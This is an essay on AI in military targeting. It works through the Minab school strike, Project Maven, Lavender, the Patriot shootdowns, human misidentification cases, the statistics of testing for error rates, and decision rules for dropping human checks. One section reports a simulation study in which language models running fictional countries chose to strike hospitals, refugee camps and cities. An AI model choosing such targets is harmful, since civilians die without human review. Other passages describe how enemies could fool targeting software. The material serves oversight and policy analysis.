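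The mission found that American forces meant to hit the building, and that their failure to identify it as a school went "beyond mere negligence". According to the passages quoted by Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, it concluded that they had acted "wilfully", meaning with recklessness. This serious accusation does not require anyone to have known that children were inside. Some headlines said that the United States had intentionally attacked a school, which can easily mislead.

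The mission's report is public, unlike the American investigation, but the mission had no access to American targeting files. Shalev writes that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission cited agreement among credible civil society organisations on the role of outdated intelligence. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

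Lawyers disagree about how much fault the known facts show. Just Security argued, before the mission reported, that an error caused by outdated records would fall well short of the intent needed for prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. But it thought the failure to verify the target had probably broken the laws of war. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, considers the failure so obvious that it is hard to argue the planners did not at least consciously accept the risk. Human Rights Watch (2026) also rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake".

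The remedy that would work depends partly on whether the staff saw signs that something was wrong. If they saw none, they needed better information. If they saw warnings and carried on, a better database alone would not have saved the school, because they could have ignored its warnings too.

### Central Command's changes

Central Command has since changed how it checks targets, according to a Bloomberg report that The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relayed on 22 September. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the Maven software, on dozens of changes to the system. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before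 anyone authorises a strike.

These changes address the right problem. An automated comparison with a public map might well have flagged the building, which the Pentagon called a naval facility but people in Minab knew as a school. The House bill would instead require commanders to verify AI-generated targets without AI. Either method could have caught this mistake if it used information from outside the original record.

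Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases itself. That restriction is sensible, since a faulty program with permission to rewrite target records could do a lot of damage. But it means a person has to receive each warning, investigate it and get the entry changed. In 2019 the analyst's warning did not lead to a correction. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence will cause more deadly errors, and Central Command has published no figures on how many mistakes the new checks find.

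### What a better check would have caught and cost

More time with the same database entry would probably have achieved little, since an officer could have studied the label "naval facility" for an hour and still approved the strike. A force can therefore satisfy a human-judgement requirement in form without catching an error, because the person sees the same wrong record as the machine. Replacing the person with an autonomous weapon would not have helped either, since a weapon given the same coordinates and label might have hit the same building.

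A current satellite picture and a short web search would very likely have raised doubts about the target. Suppose such a search takes 10 minutes per target. Searching for 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or just over eight hours each for a team of 20. If 50 targets looked doubtful and each took two more hours to resolve, each team member would need another five hours. Even if these invented figures are several times too low, a military planning to attack fixed buildings could find the time before the war begins.

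The possible loss of life easily justified that effort. Suppose destroying a real naval building would save two soldiers, while hitting a full school would kill 156 people. The firing threshold is then 156/158, or about 0.99, so a 2% chance that the building was a full school would have been reason enough to hold fire. As on the USS Vincennes, the main mistake was the probability estimate, since the staff seem to have treated the building as certainly military.

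Removing the school from the list would not have hurt the American force, because it was not a military target. But a rule that automatically removed every flagged building would also remove real targets. Some barracks have sports fields, and Iran could easily protect a missile store by labeling it as a school on a public map. Sending flagged buildings to an analyst avoids much of that problem, though it takes longer.

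Delaying the strike until the afternoon might have saved most of the children, even if planners had learned nothing new in the meantime. Iran had already ordered its schools to close, and parents were on their way, so the building would probably have been almost empty by then. Waiting would have made the attack less of a surprise, and people at the neighbouring base might have left. But planners could have hit the base that morning and left this one building until later.

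One strike out of 13,500 is not enough to work out the error rate of Maven or of the people using it.

Delaying the strike to check the school would have done little harm, but the same delay can be dangerous when a target moves. If a missile launcher has just come out of a tunnel, a 10-minute search could give its crew enough time to fire at a city or a base and drive away.

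## What removing the human check does to civilians

If a launcher could be gone in 10 minutes, a commander might drop the human check and let a weapon attack anything its software identifies as a launcher. The danger to civilians then depends on how often the software is wrong and how many strikes the weapon makes.

Suppose a force that checks every target makes 100 strikes, and 10% of them are wrongful, so it hits 10 wrong targets. Without the check, it makes 1,000 strikes, and its software is accurate enough that only 4% are wrongful. It now hits 40 wrong targets, although each strike is less likely to be a mistake. With ten times as many strikes, the error rate would have to fall to 1% to keep the number of wrongful strikes at 10.

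The extra strikes also destroy more real targets, 960 instead of 90. If most of these are launchers about to fire at a city, dropping the check could save more civilians than it kills, though the saved and the killed would probably belong to different groups. The benefit is much smaller if most are low-ranking fighters asleep at home. The 4% error rate may also rise, because a force tends to attack its clearest targets first and the evidence gets weaker as it works down the list.

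In a campaign of 13,500 strikes, like the American one in Iran, each percentage point of error would mean 135 wrongful strikes. Hudson points out that there is no public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm, whereas software developers with an "error budget" stop releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level. A military that adopted the idea would need to limit the number of wrongful strikes as well as the rate, because a fixed rate allows more deaths as strikes increase.

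### How software gets targets wrong

Image-recognition software does worse in places that look unlike the pictures it was trained on. In her book on Project Maven, the programme behind the Pentagon's Maven software, the journalist Katrina Manson reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and sometimes below 10%. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these figures from an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept.

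An enemy can also exploit the features the software relies on. If the software recognises launchers by their tubes, a crew can hide the tubes under the roof of a bus, and the software will miss the launcher. If engineers respond by making it more likely to classify buses as launchers, it may attack a bus full of passengers. Disguises fool people too. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that fighters would have stopped pretending to be civilians long ago if the trick never worked on soldiers.

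Software can also identify an object correctly but lack the context to establish why it is there. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the three men inside were farm workers driving home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

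The software correctly detected a vehicle. A person decided to attack it, so the human check was still in place, but an autonomous weapon would have had no more information about the olive press than the commander did. The case also shows that better detection can endanger civilians, because nobody was considering an attack on the vehicle until Maven found it.

Errors can also pass from one program to the next. The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who warns that militaries chain together several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws. If one program assigns a phone to the wrong man, a second may track him accurately to his house and a third may select a suitable bomb.

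A software fault can be present in every copy of a program. Suppose 100 drone crews each come across a harmless new model of tractor, and each crew has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a gun. On average they will attack 10 tractors, and word of the first mistake may prevent some of the others. Now suppose 100 autonomous drones share one program, which has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it mistake this tractor for a gun. The average is still 10, but the drones will attack either no tractors or all 100. Scharre warned in 2016 that autonomous weapons of the same type could all go on attacking the wrong targets until they ran out of ammunition. However, engineers can correct a fault in every copy with one update, which is much harder to do with soldiers' habits.

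### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks.

On 22 March a battery's software misidentified a British Tornado jet as an Iraqi radar-homing missile. Coco (2023) writes in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that the operators had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the machine but trusted it, partly because they lacked proper training, and both of the jet's crew members died.

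Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early-warning plane had reported them as friendly, but the Patriot battery did not match that report to its own radar track, and its software classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, found that the operator ordered the launchers into their operating mode without examining the track. The system fired by itself a few seconds later and killed the pilot.

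The Tornado's crew died after people accepted a machine's identification. In the Navy case, the operator decided to switch the launchers on, and the weapon then fired automatically. Neither case shows what a Patriot would do with nobody present. But in both, the software misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile, and a person had the authority to prevent the launch and didn't use it. CNA also lists several earlier chances to avoid the Navy pilot's death. For example, planners could have set up corridors for aircraft returning to base.

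No civilians died in either incident, but the same misreading of a radar track could have killed a planeload of passengers. Coco asks what the legal consequences would have been if one of the aircraft had been civilian.

### Lavender

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report relies on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 10% were wrong, and then approved wide use of the list. They also said officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

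The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' account is detailed, and several of them described the same practice, but outsiders have no records to check it against.

If the account is right, a 10% error rate across 37,000 names means 3,700 people were wrongly marked to be killed, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. A 20-second check could have caught few of these mistakes, because confirming that someone is a man does not show that he belongs to Hamas. At that speed, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 37,000 hours, which is more than 150 people working full time for six weeks.

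The same officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked. The army says it assesses the expected harm to civilians for every target. If the officers are right, misidentification accounts for only a small part of the danger to civilians. In 100 strikes on junior militants, a 10% error rate would mean 10 people wrongly targeted, while the allowance would permit up to 1,500 or 2,000 bystander deaths. Even if Lavender made no errors, the allowance would still permit those bystander deaths.

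The number of targets may therefore have mattered more than the error rate. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* contrasts the Israeli army's argument that such systems improve precision with the speed at which they produce targets. It quotes Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the Lavender report, who thinks AI gave Israel the results of carpet bombing while preserving the appearance of a data-driven campaign. Abraham is making a judgement about motives, but a more precise weapon can kill more civilians in total if an army uses it far more often.

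### Maven in Somalia

Somalia is one of the few places with figures from before and after a military introduced AI targeting. Maven's image recognition arrived at Baledogle, an airfield used by American special forces, in December 2017. In an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the two years before its arrival with those in the two years after.

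| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from an increase in the number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from strikes becoming deadlier on average.

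The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the increase could be chance. If the true risk per strike had not changed, a gap this large would still appear roughly one time in four.

The larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, while private contractors took on a bigger role. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without Maven.

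Strike counts from later years suggest that presidents' policies affected the number of strikes more than Maven did. Common Dreams cites a count of 51 strikes during Joe Biden's four years, compared with 63 in 2019 alone, under Trump. The Pentagon kept developing Maven under Biden, so software can't explain the fall. The number rose again when Trump returned, and *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), by Dave DeCamp, reports a record number of strikes in 2026, with a month left in the year.

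A better test would compare strikes made under the same rules with and without Maven. Iraq and Syria can't serve as the comparison, because Maven reached them the same month it reached Somalia. The Pentagon could run the test with its own records if it noted when AI helped find a target, but it rarely discloses when AI was used this way. The Intercept concedes that drawing significant conclusions from public information is "nigh impossible".

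Even the number of deaths is in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that a Pentagon inquiry into that strike found the forces had followed standard procedures. Common Dreams quoted Airwars' minimum as 92 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, but Airwars' figures for the two periods in the comparison add up to 104, presumably because the two counts use different rules about which strikes and reports to include. Africa Command stopped publishing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so the newest strikes will be even harder to study.

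The comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. It also doesn't support the claim that AI made American strikes safer, and Shabibi found no other evidence for that claim. But looser rules could have done enough harm to hide a real improvement in accuracy.

More recent cases are just as hard to interpret. American aircraft struck militia sites in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, after the attack on Tower 22, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped identify targets. Airwars reports that the military later accepted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military's acknowledgement is not enough to establish whether the cause was a software error, a human error or the blast radius of a bomb.

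### Language models choosing targets

A simulation can show what software does when nobody checks its decisions. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had language models run six fictional countries through a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, a country could take up to three of 30 available actions, five of which were strikes on plainly civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

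| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target struck | Average civilian targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

The models chose these strikes less often than the percentages suggest. Six countries taking up to three actions per turn over 14 turns can take up to 252 actions, so LLaMA's 3.47 strikes are about 1.4% of that maximum. The strikes also came in clusters. For every model, simulations with at least one strike had about five on average. One strike may have provoked others, or the six countries may have reacted alike because the same model ran all of them.

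These mistakes also differed from those a Patriot makes. The menu labelled the hospital correctly, so a model that struck it had chosen a civilian target without misidentifying it. Better cameras would not have prevented these strikes, but a person reading the order would probably have noticed that the target was a hospital.

Drinkall tested general-purpose models without military training and did not claim to predict how a fielded system would behave. The models played national leaders rather than officers who select targets, nobody ran the same game with human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the differences between the models suggest that a military choosing a model is also choosing how much risk to civilians it accepts.

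### How often people misidentify targets

Removing a human check would be a smaller loss if people were bad at checking, and plenty of evidence shows that they make deadly mistakes. CNA found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In these cases, troops or pilots deliberately attacked people they mistook for fighters.

On 15 May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. None of the people wore headscarves, so the soldiers thought they were men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack. The people were girls aged 6 to 17 who were cutting grass for their animals with sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl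 and wounded four.

More time did not prevent a similar mistake in Uruzgan province in February 2010. A drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours while the occupants drove around, stopped to pray and ended up 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly about to attack. Image analysts told the crew that children were in the vehicles, but the crew didn't tell the ground force. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The human check failed because the person making the decision did not have the analysts' information.

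*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) recounts other deadly errors by American forces, including the 2015 bombing of an Afghan hospital, which killed 42 staff and patients, and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians. Lawfare argues that the Minab school strike is part of the same pattern, and that the main fault lies in how the Pentagon selects targets rather than in AI.

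People also shoot at their own side. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E jets were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, published soon afterwards, cites people familiar with the incident who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so a Kuwaiti pilot might well have expected an attack. A former US fighter pilot found the mistake perplexing, because the standard procedure is to check for a friendly electronic signal and then look at the aircraft. If the early account is correct, a trained pilot shot down three large, familiar allied jets.

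None of these cases gives a human error rate. A hundred wrongful strikes caused by misidentification would be a 1% error rate if people made 10,000 decisions to fire, but 10% if they made only 1,000. CNA's "about half" is misidentification's share of the casualties, so it doesn't give the error rate either. Even software that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would prevent only that half. Most of the other casualties were bystanders near a real target.

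CNA also found that better equipment does not protect civilians by itself. In Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite good cameras and precise weapons. The chain of command was complicated, and information didn't reach the people who needed it. The forces had also become careless about the rest of the process because they trusted the drones' precision.

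According to CNA, a key reason civilian casualties fell under McChrystal was that forces exercised judgement earlier. They studied normal daily life in an area before an operation and placed snipers where they would reduce the need for air strikes. Knowing that girls cut grass on a ridge every morning is far more useful than having ten extra seconds to look at them. Planners could also apply that knowledge to an autonomous weapon, for instance by excluding the ridge from its search area.

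### Heller's case for machines

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He argues that critics compare them with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and controls his fear, but a real soldier may not have slept for 36 hours and may have just watched a friend die.

His legal argument is that telling fighters from civilians usually depends on things a sensor can detect. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking. Someone who raises his hands or waves a white flag is legally surrendering, even if his enemies doubt his sincerity. Recognising these signs means identifying objects and movements, which machines already do well and are getting better at. A machine also has no instinct to protect itself, so it can wait for more information when a frightened soldier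 would shoot.

Trabucco and Heller also report in *Beyond the Ban* that noise, heat, lack of sleep and doing several things at once make soldiers worse at identifying targets. In battle, soldiers are quicker to see an unknown vehicle as an enemy than as a friend, and people holding a gun are more likely to think that others are holding one. They argue that if machines ever do better, a ban on autonomous weapons would mean preferring more deaths to fewer merely because humans do the killing.

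Heller admits that people will sometimes have the advantage over machines. He discusses a case from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real and she doesn't shout a word such as "toy", a person is more likely than a machine to understand that the children are playing. He also accepts that machines will have difficulty judging whether the military value of a strike justifies the expected harm to civilians, though he doubts that soldiers are any better at this.

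The weakest part of the case is the evidence that machines can already identify targets well enough. Heller cites software that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy and a security system that recognises some types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. Neither test involved people trying to hide. Even 95% accuracy may not be good enough where fighters are rare, as in the earlier example of the quiet district.

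Heller's prediction could still come true. Software has improved much since he made it in 2023, while soldiers still get tired and frightened. But he thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they will make war easier to start, because fewer soldiers and civilians will die in each war. This is the problem of strike volume on a larger scale. If a weapon halves the civilian deaths in each war but leads to twice as many wars, the total number of civilian deaths stays the same.

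### Comparing human and machine accuracy

In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. With Maven's help, however, one operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it.

These figures are nearly three years old and probably a poor guide to current software. They also don't separate missed targets from false identifications, so the same accuracy figure could describe software that overlooks 40% of tanks or software that finds every tank but also labels tractors as tanks. The first leaves soldiers exposed to the tanks it misses but may never attack a civilian, while the second is far more dangerous to farmers.

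A newer figure that would settle the matter is hard to find. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about Maven in November 2026, a spokesperson called the company's technology critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply quoted in Bot Mutiny contains no accuracy figure.

A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes and information, then count wrongful strikes and missed threats separately. Trabucco and Heller suggest breaking the task into steps. To spare a civilian lorry carrying building supplies, for example, a soldier or a machine must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a lorry and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load isn't ammunition. Software might be much better than people at the early steps but worse at the last one. A force could then use software for the steps it does better and keep a person for the rest.

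It should also test people and software together. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm (2022)*, a later CNA study of thousands of incidents, describes a pilot who linked information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Software that detected the mismatch could have warned the pilot without being able to fire.

### Open sea and city streets

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two of his own men.

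Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep making such decisions in close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where little can confuse a sensor. On a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos thinks software can calculate the probabilities but can't judge what is happening, and that more data won't change this.

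The base rate explains much of the difference, whatever software can understand. Suppose that 95 of every 100 objects flying fast and low towards a warship are missiles, and that software fires at 95% of the missiles and 5% of everything else. On average, it would fire at about one harmless object for every 360 missiles. In a street where only one person in a hundred is a fighter, the same software would attack about five civilians for every fighter. It would probably be less accurate in the street, so the real gap should be wider.

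A human check can therefore catch far more errors in the street than at sea, where the delay is also more dangerous. But aircraft can be misidentified too, as Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns and the three F-15s show. CNA similarly notes that air defence poses little danger to civilians but a real danger to friendly aircraft.

Ramos has good reason to say that streets are harder for machines. His claim that software can never replace human judgement there is weaker, because people also struggle in streets and mountains. He had experienced soldiers, air support and several sources that agreed, and he still got it wrong. He writes that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions.

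A force fighting in a city could take up that suggestion by requiring the software and a person to agree before anyone fires. If each would wrongly choose to attack 5% of civilians, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would choose to attack only about 2 or 3 civilians in every 1,000. But if each recognised 90% of fighters, both would recognise only 81%, and the rest could still shoot at the force's soldiers.

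## Deciding when the weapon's error rate is unknown

The 5% and 90% in that calculation are invented. A real force would have to estimate its software's error rate from tests, and even a weapon that makes no errors in those tests could still be dangerous.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a weapon has a probability e of attacking a harmless object, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

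(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small error rates, the upper bound after n error-free trials is close to e = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 error-free trials, the bound is about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,750 with one error.

All 3,000 trials must use harmless objects, since attacking a real tank is never a wrongful strike. Testers need a separate set of real targets to measure missed threats.

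The chance that the weapon is safe depends on how likely it was to be safe before the trials as well as on their results, so the bound does not mean that the weapon has a 95% chance of being safe. If 99 of every 100 designs had an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other never made a mistake, a weapon that completed 3,000 trials without an error would still have an 83% chance of being one of the faulty designs.

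Tests with a few failures are also easy to misread. A weapon that gets 95 of 100 trials right may really be right only 90% of the time. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) similarly found that it can be overconfident to approve landing-control software based only on its observed success rate.

Estimating the error rate also depends on somebody noticing the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the rule of three to side effects and cautions that detecting none does not prove that a treatment has none. Staff can inspect every target on a test range, but investigators in a war may learn of only half the wrongful strikes. In that case, 3,000 strikes with no known error would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1 in 500.

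Very low error rates are the hardest to demonstrate. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher.

But a rate that sounds low can still lead to many deaths. Scharre imagines a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces. Showing a rate that low would take about 30,000 trials without an error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 60 Patriot batteries were on the ground while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A Pentagon advisory panel estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At 1 in 10,000 per observation, they would have attacked hundreds of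 them. They shot down two, which was a tiny share of the observations but 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements.

### How war breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the war. Suppose a weapon always mistakes a bus with luggage on its roof for a rocket launcher. If such buses make up 1 in 2,000 of the harmless objects in the tests, the weapon has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If an evacuation then raises their share to 1 in 20 harmless vehicles, the error rate becomes 5%, or 50 times the bound from the tests, although the weapon has not changed.

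An enemy can cause such a change on purpose. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking" because it exploits the weapon's predictable behaviour without breaking into its computers. Testers can have people play the enemy, but a real enemy may have months to watch the weapon in action. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that the case for autonomy is strongest when jamming has cut the link to the operator, which is also when nobody can call off a mistaken attack.

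Old test results have some value after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much value they keep for a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and must now drive in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. A force moving from open desert into a city would expect more danger, so its old results should count for even less.

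Software updates cause a similar problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) describes a case in which a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 80% sure that its new version is safer. The new version could need another 69 million miles of testing, because a cautious assessor has to allow for the 20% chance that the update made it worse.

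Some software can change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices for how well they suit AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and may remember earlier work. In one of its scenarios, an agent passes its picture of the battlefield from one shift to the next and mixes its own guesses with real observations. The version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

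Finally, copies of the same software tend to fail together. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers failed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing over land would have missed the fault, whether it used one aircraft eight times or eight aircraft once each.

This makes it easy to overestimate how much a test has shown. Suppose testers show the same 30 scenes to 100 drones running identical software and record 3,000 trials without an error. If the drones always react alike, the testers have really run only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Slight differences in camera angle may make the drones react a little differently. If m copies see each scene and their errors have a correlation of r, then n trials are worth approximately

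n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 100 copies and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275, and the bound is about 1.1%. Richard and colleagues make the same point about agents whose steps build on one another: related errors can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

Human crews make related mistakes too, especially if they had the same training or received the same false report, but rarely all at once. Scharre advises militaries to consider both how often one copy of a weapon fails and how much damage all the copies in use could do before anyone stopped them.

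### American testing capacity

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing of weapons in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff. *Weapon Systems Testing*, published by the Government Accountability Office in June 2026, lists 89 civilian positions at the office before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

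Staff who remained after the cuts told the GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These staff have an obvious interest in more staffing, but the GAO also concluded that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can oversee testing. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year and help deliver weapons to troops faster.

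Fewer overseers means fewer independent people to ask whether 3,000 trials really amount to only 30, though the number of trials may not fall, because the armed services run their own. Outsiders will also find it harder to check. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was ending the office's public reports.

Arms Control Today reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill proposes an incident database and would give the office the added job of checking that autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

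### One choice under several rules

Suppose a force must decide whether to remove the human check for the next month. It doesn't know whether its machine is good or bad. The table gives the deaths in each case.

| | Machine is good | Machine is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the check | 20 (5 civilians, 15 soldiers) | 20 (5 civilians, 15 soldiers) |
| Remove the check | 10 (8 civilians, 2 soldiers) | 90 (88 civilians, 2 soldiers) |

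The most familiar rule is to minimise expected deaths. If b is the probability that the machine is bad, removing the check leads to an expected

10(1 − b) + 90b = 10 + 80b

deaths. This is less than 20 only if b is below 1 in 8. Like the firing threshold for a single target, the answer depends on a probability and the losses on each side. The rule assumes that the force can put a reasonable number on b and that only the average matters. It treats a certain 20 deaths and a gamble that averages 20 as equally bad.

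One defence of averages, that good and bad luck cancel out over many decisions, doesn't work well here because a force that keeps using the same machine repeats the same luck every month. If the machine is bad and the force never notices, it will lose 900 people over ten months instead of 200.

Minimax is a rule for choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The worst case is 20 deaths with the check and 90 without it, so the force keeps the check. This rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody can justify an estimate. But under this rule the force would still keep the check if the chance of a bad machine were one in a million, and it would then almost certainly lose ten extra lives every month to avoid a very unlikely danger.

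Minimax regret compares each choice with the best choice the force could have made had it known whether the machine was good or bad. Keeping the check leads to 10 more deaths than removing it if the machine is good, while removing it leads to 70 more deaths than keeping it if the machine is bad. Keeping the check has the smaller maximum regret, so the force again keeps it. Unlike minimax, this rule accounts for missed opportunities, but both ignore how likely each case is.

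Minimax and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Suppose the enemy attacks faster, so that keeping the check leads to 60 deaths instead of 20. Keeping it is still the minimax choice, since removing it could lead to 90 deaths. But the largest regret is now 50 deaths for keeping the check and 30 for removing it, so removal is the minimax regret choice. Removal also gives fewer expected deaths, as long as the chance of a bad machine is below 62.5%. Scharre similarly argues that countries whose survival is at stake may quite logically take bigger risks with their weapons.

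A force that can't settle on one probability could use a range and plan for the worst number in it. If it is confident that the chance of a bad machine is between 5% and 20%, it should plan for 20%. Removing the check would lead to an expected 26 deaths, so the force keeps it. If the range ends at 10%, removing the check would lead to at most an expected 18 deaths, so the force removes it. The result depends on officials setting the range honestly, because they can widen it to keep the check or narrow it to remove the check.

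If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the machine is bad, removing the check lowers expected deaths from 20 to 18. Expected deaths among soldiers fall from 15 to 2, but expected civilian deaths rise from 5 to 16. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether soldiers' and civilians' deaths count equally.

### Precaution and the soldiers who die meanwhile

Under a precautionary rule, whoever wants to remove the human check must first show that the weapon is safe enough. Until they do, the check stays, even if the weapon is probably safe enough.

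Critics of precaution object that it treats the deaths under the current arrangement as if nobody had chosen them, although keeping the human check is also a decision. If the weapon is good and the force spends a year proving it, keeping the check for that year results in 156 more soldiers' deaths and 36 fewer civilian deaths than removing it at once, a net increase of 120 deaths. A soldier's family may reasonably ask why the force required proof for the new weapon when it had never required it for the old procedure.

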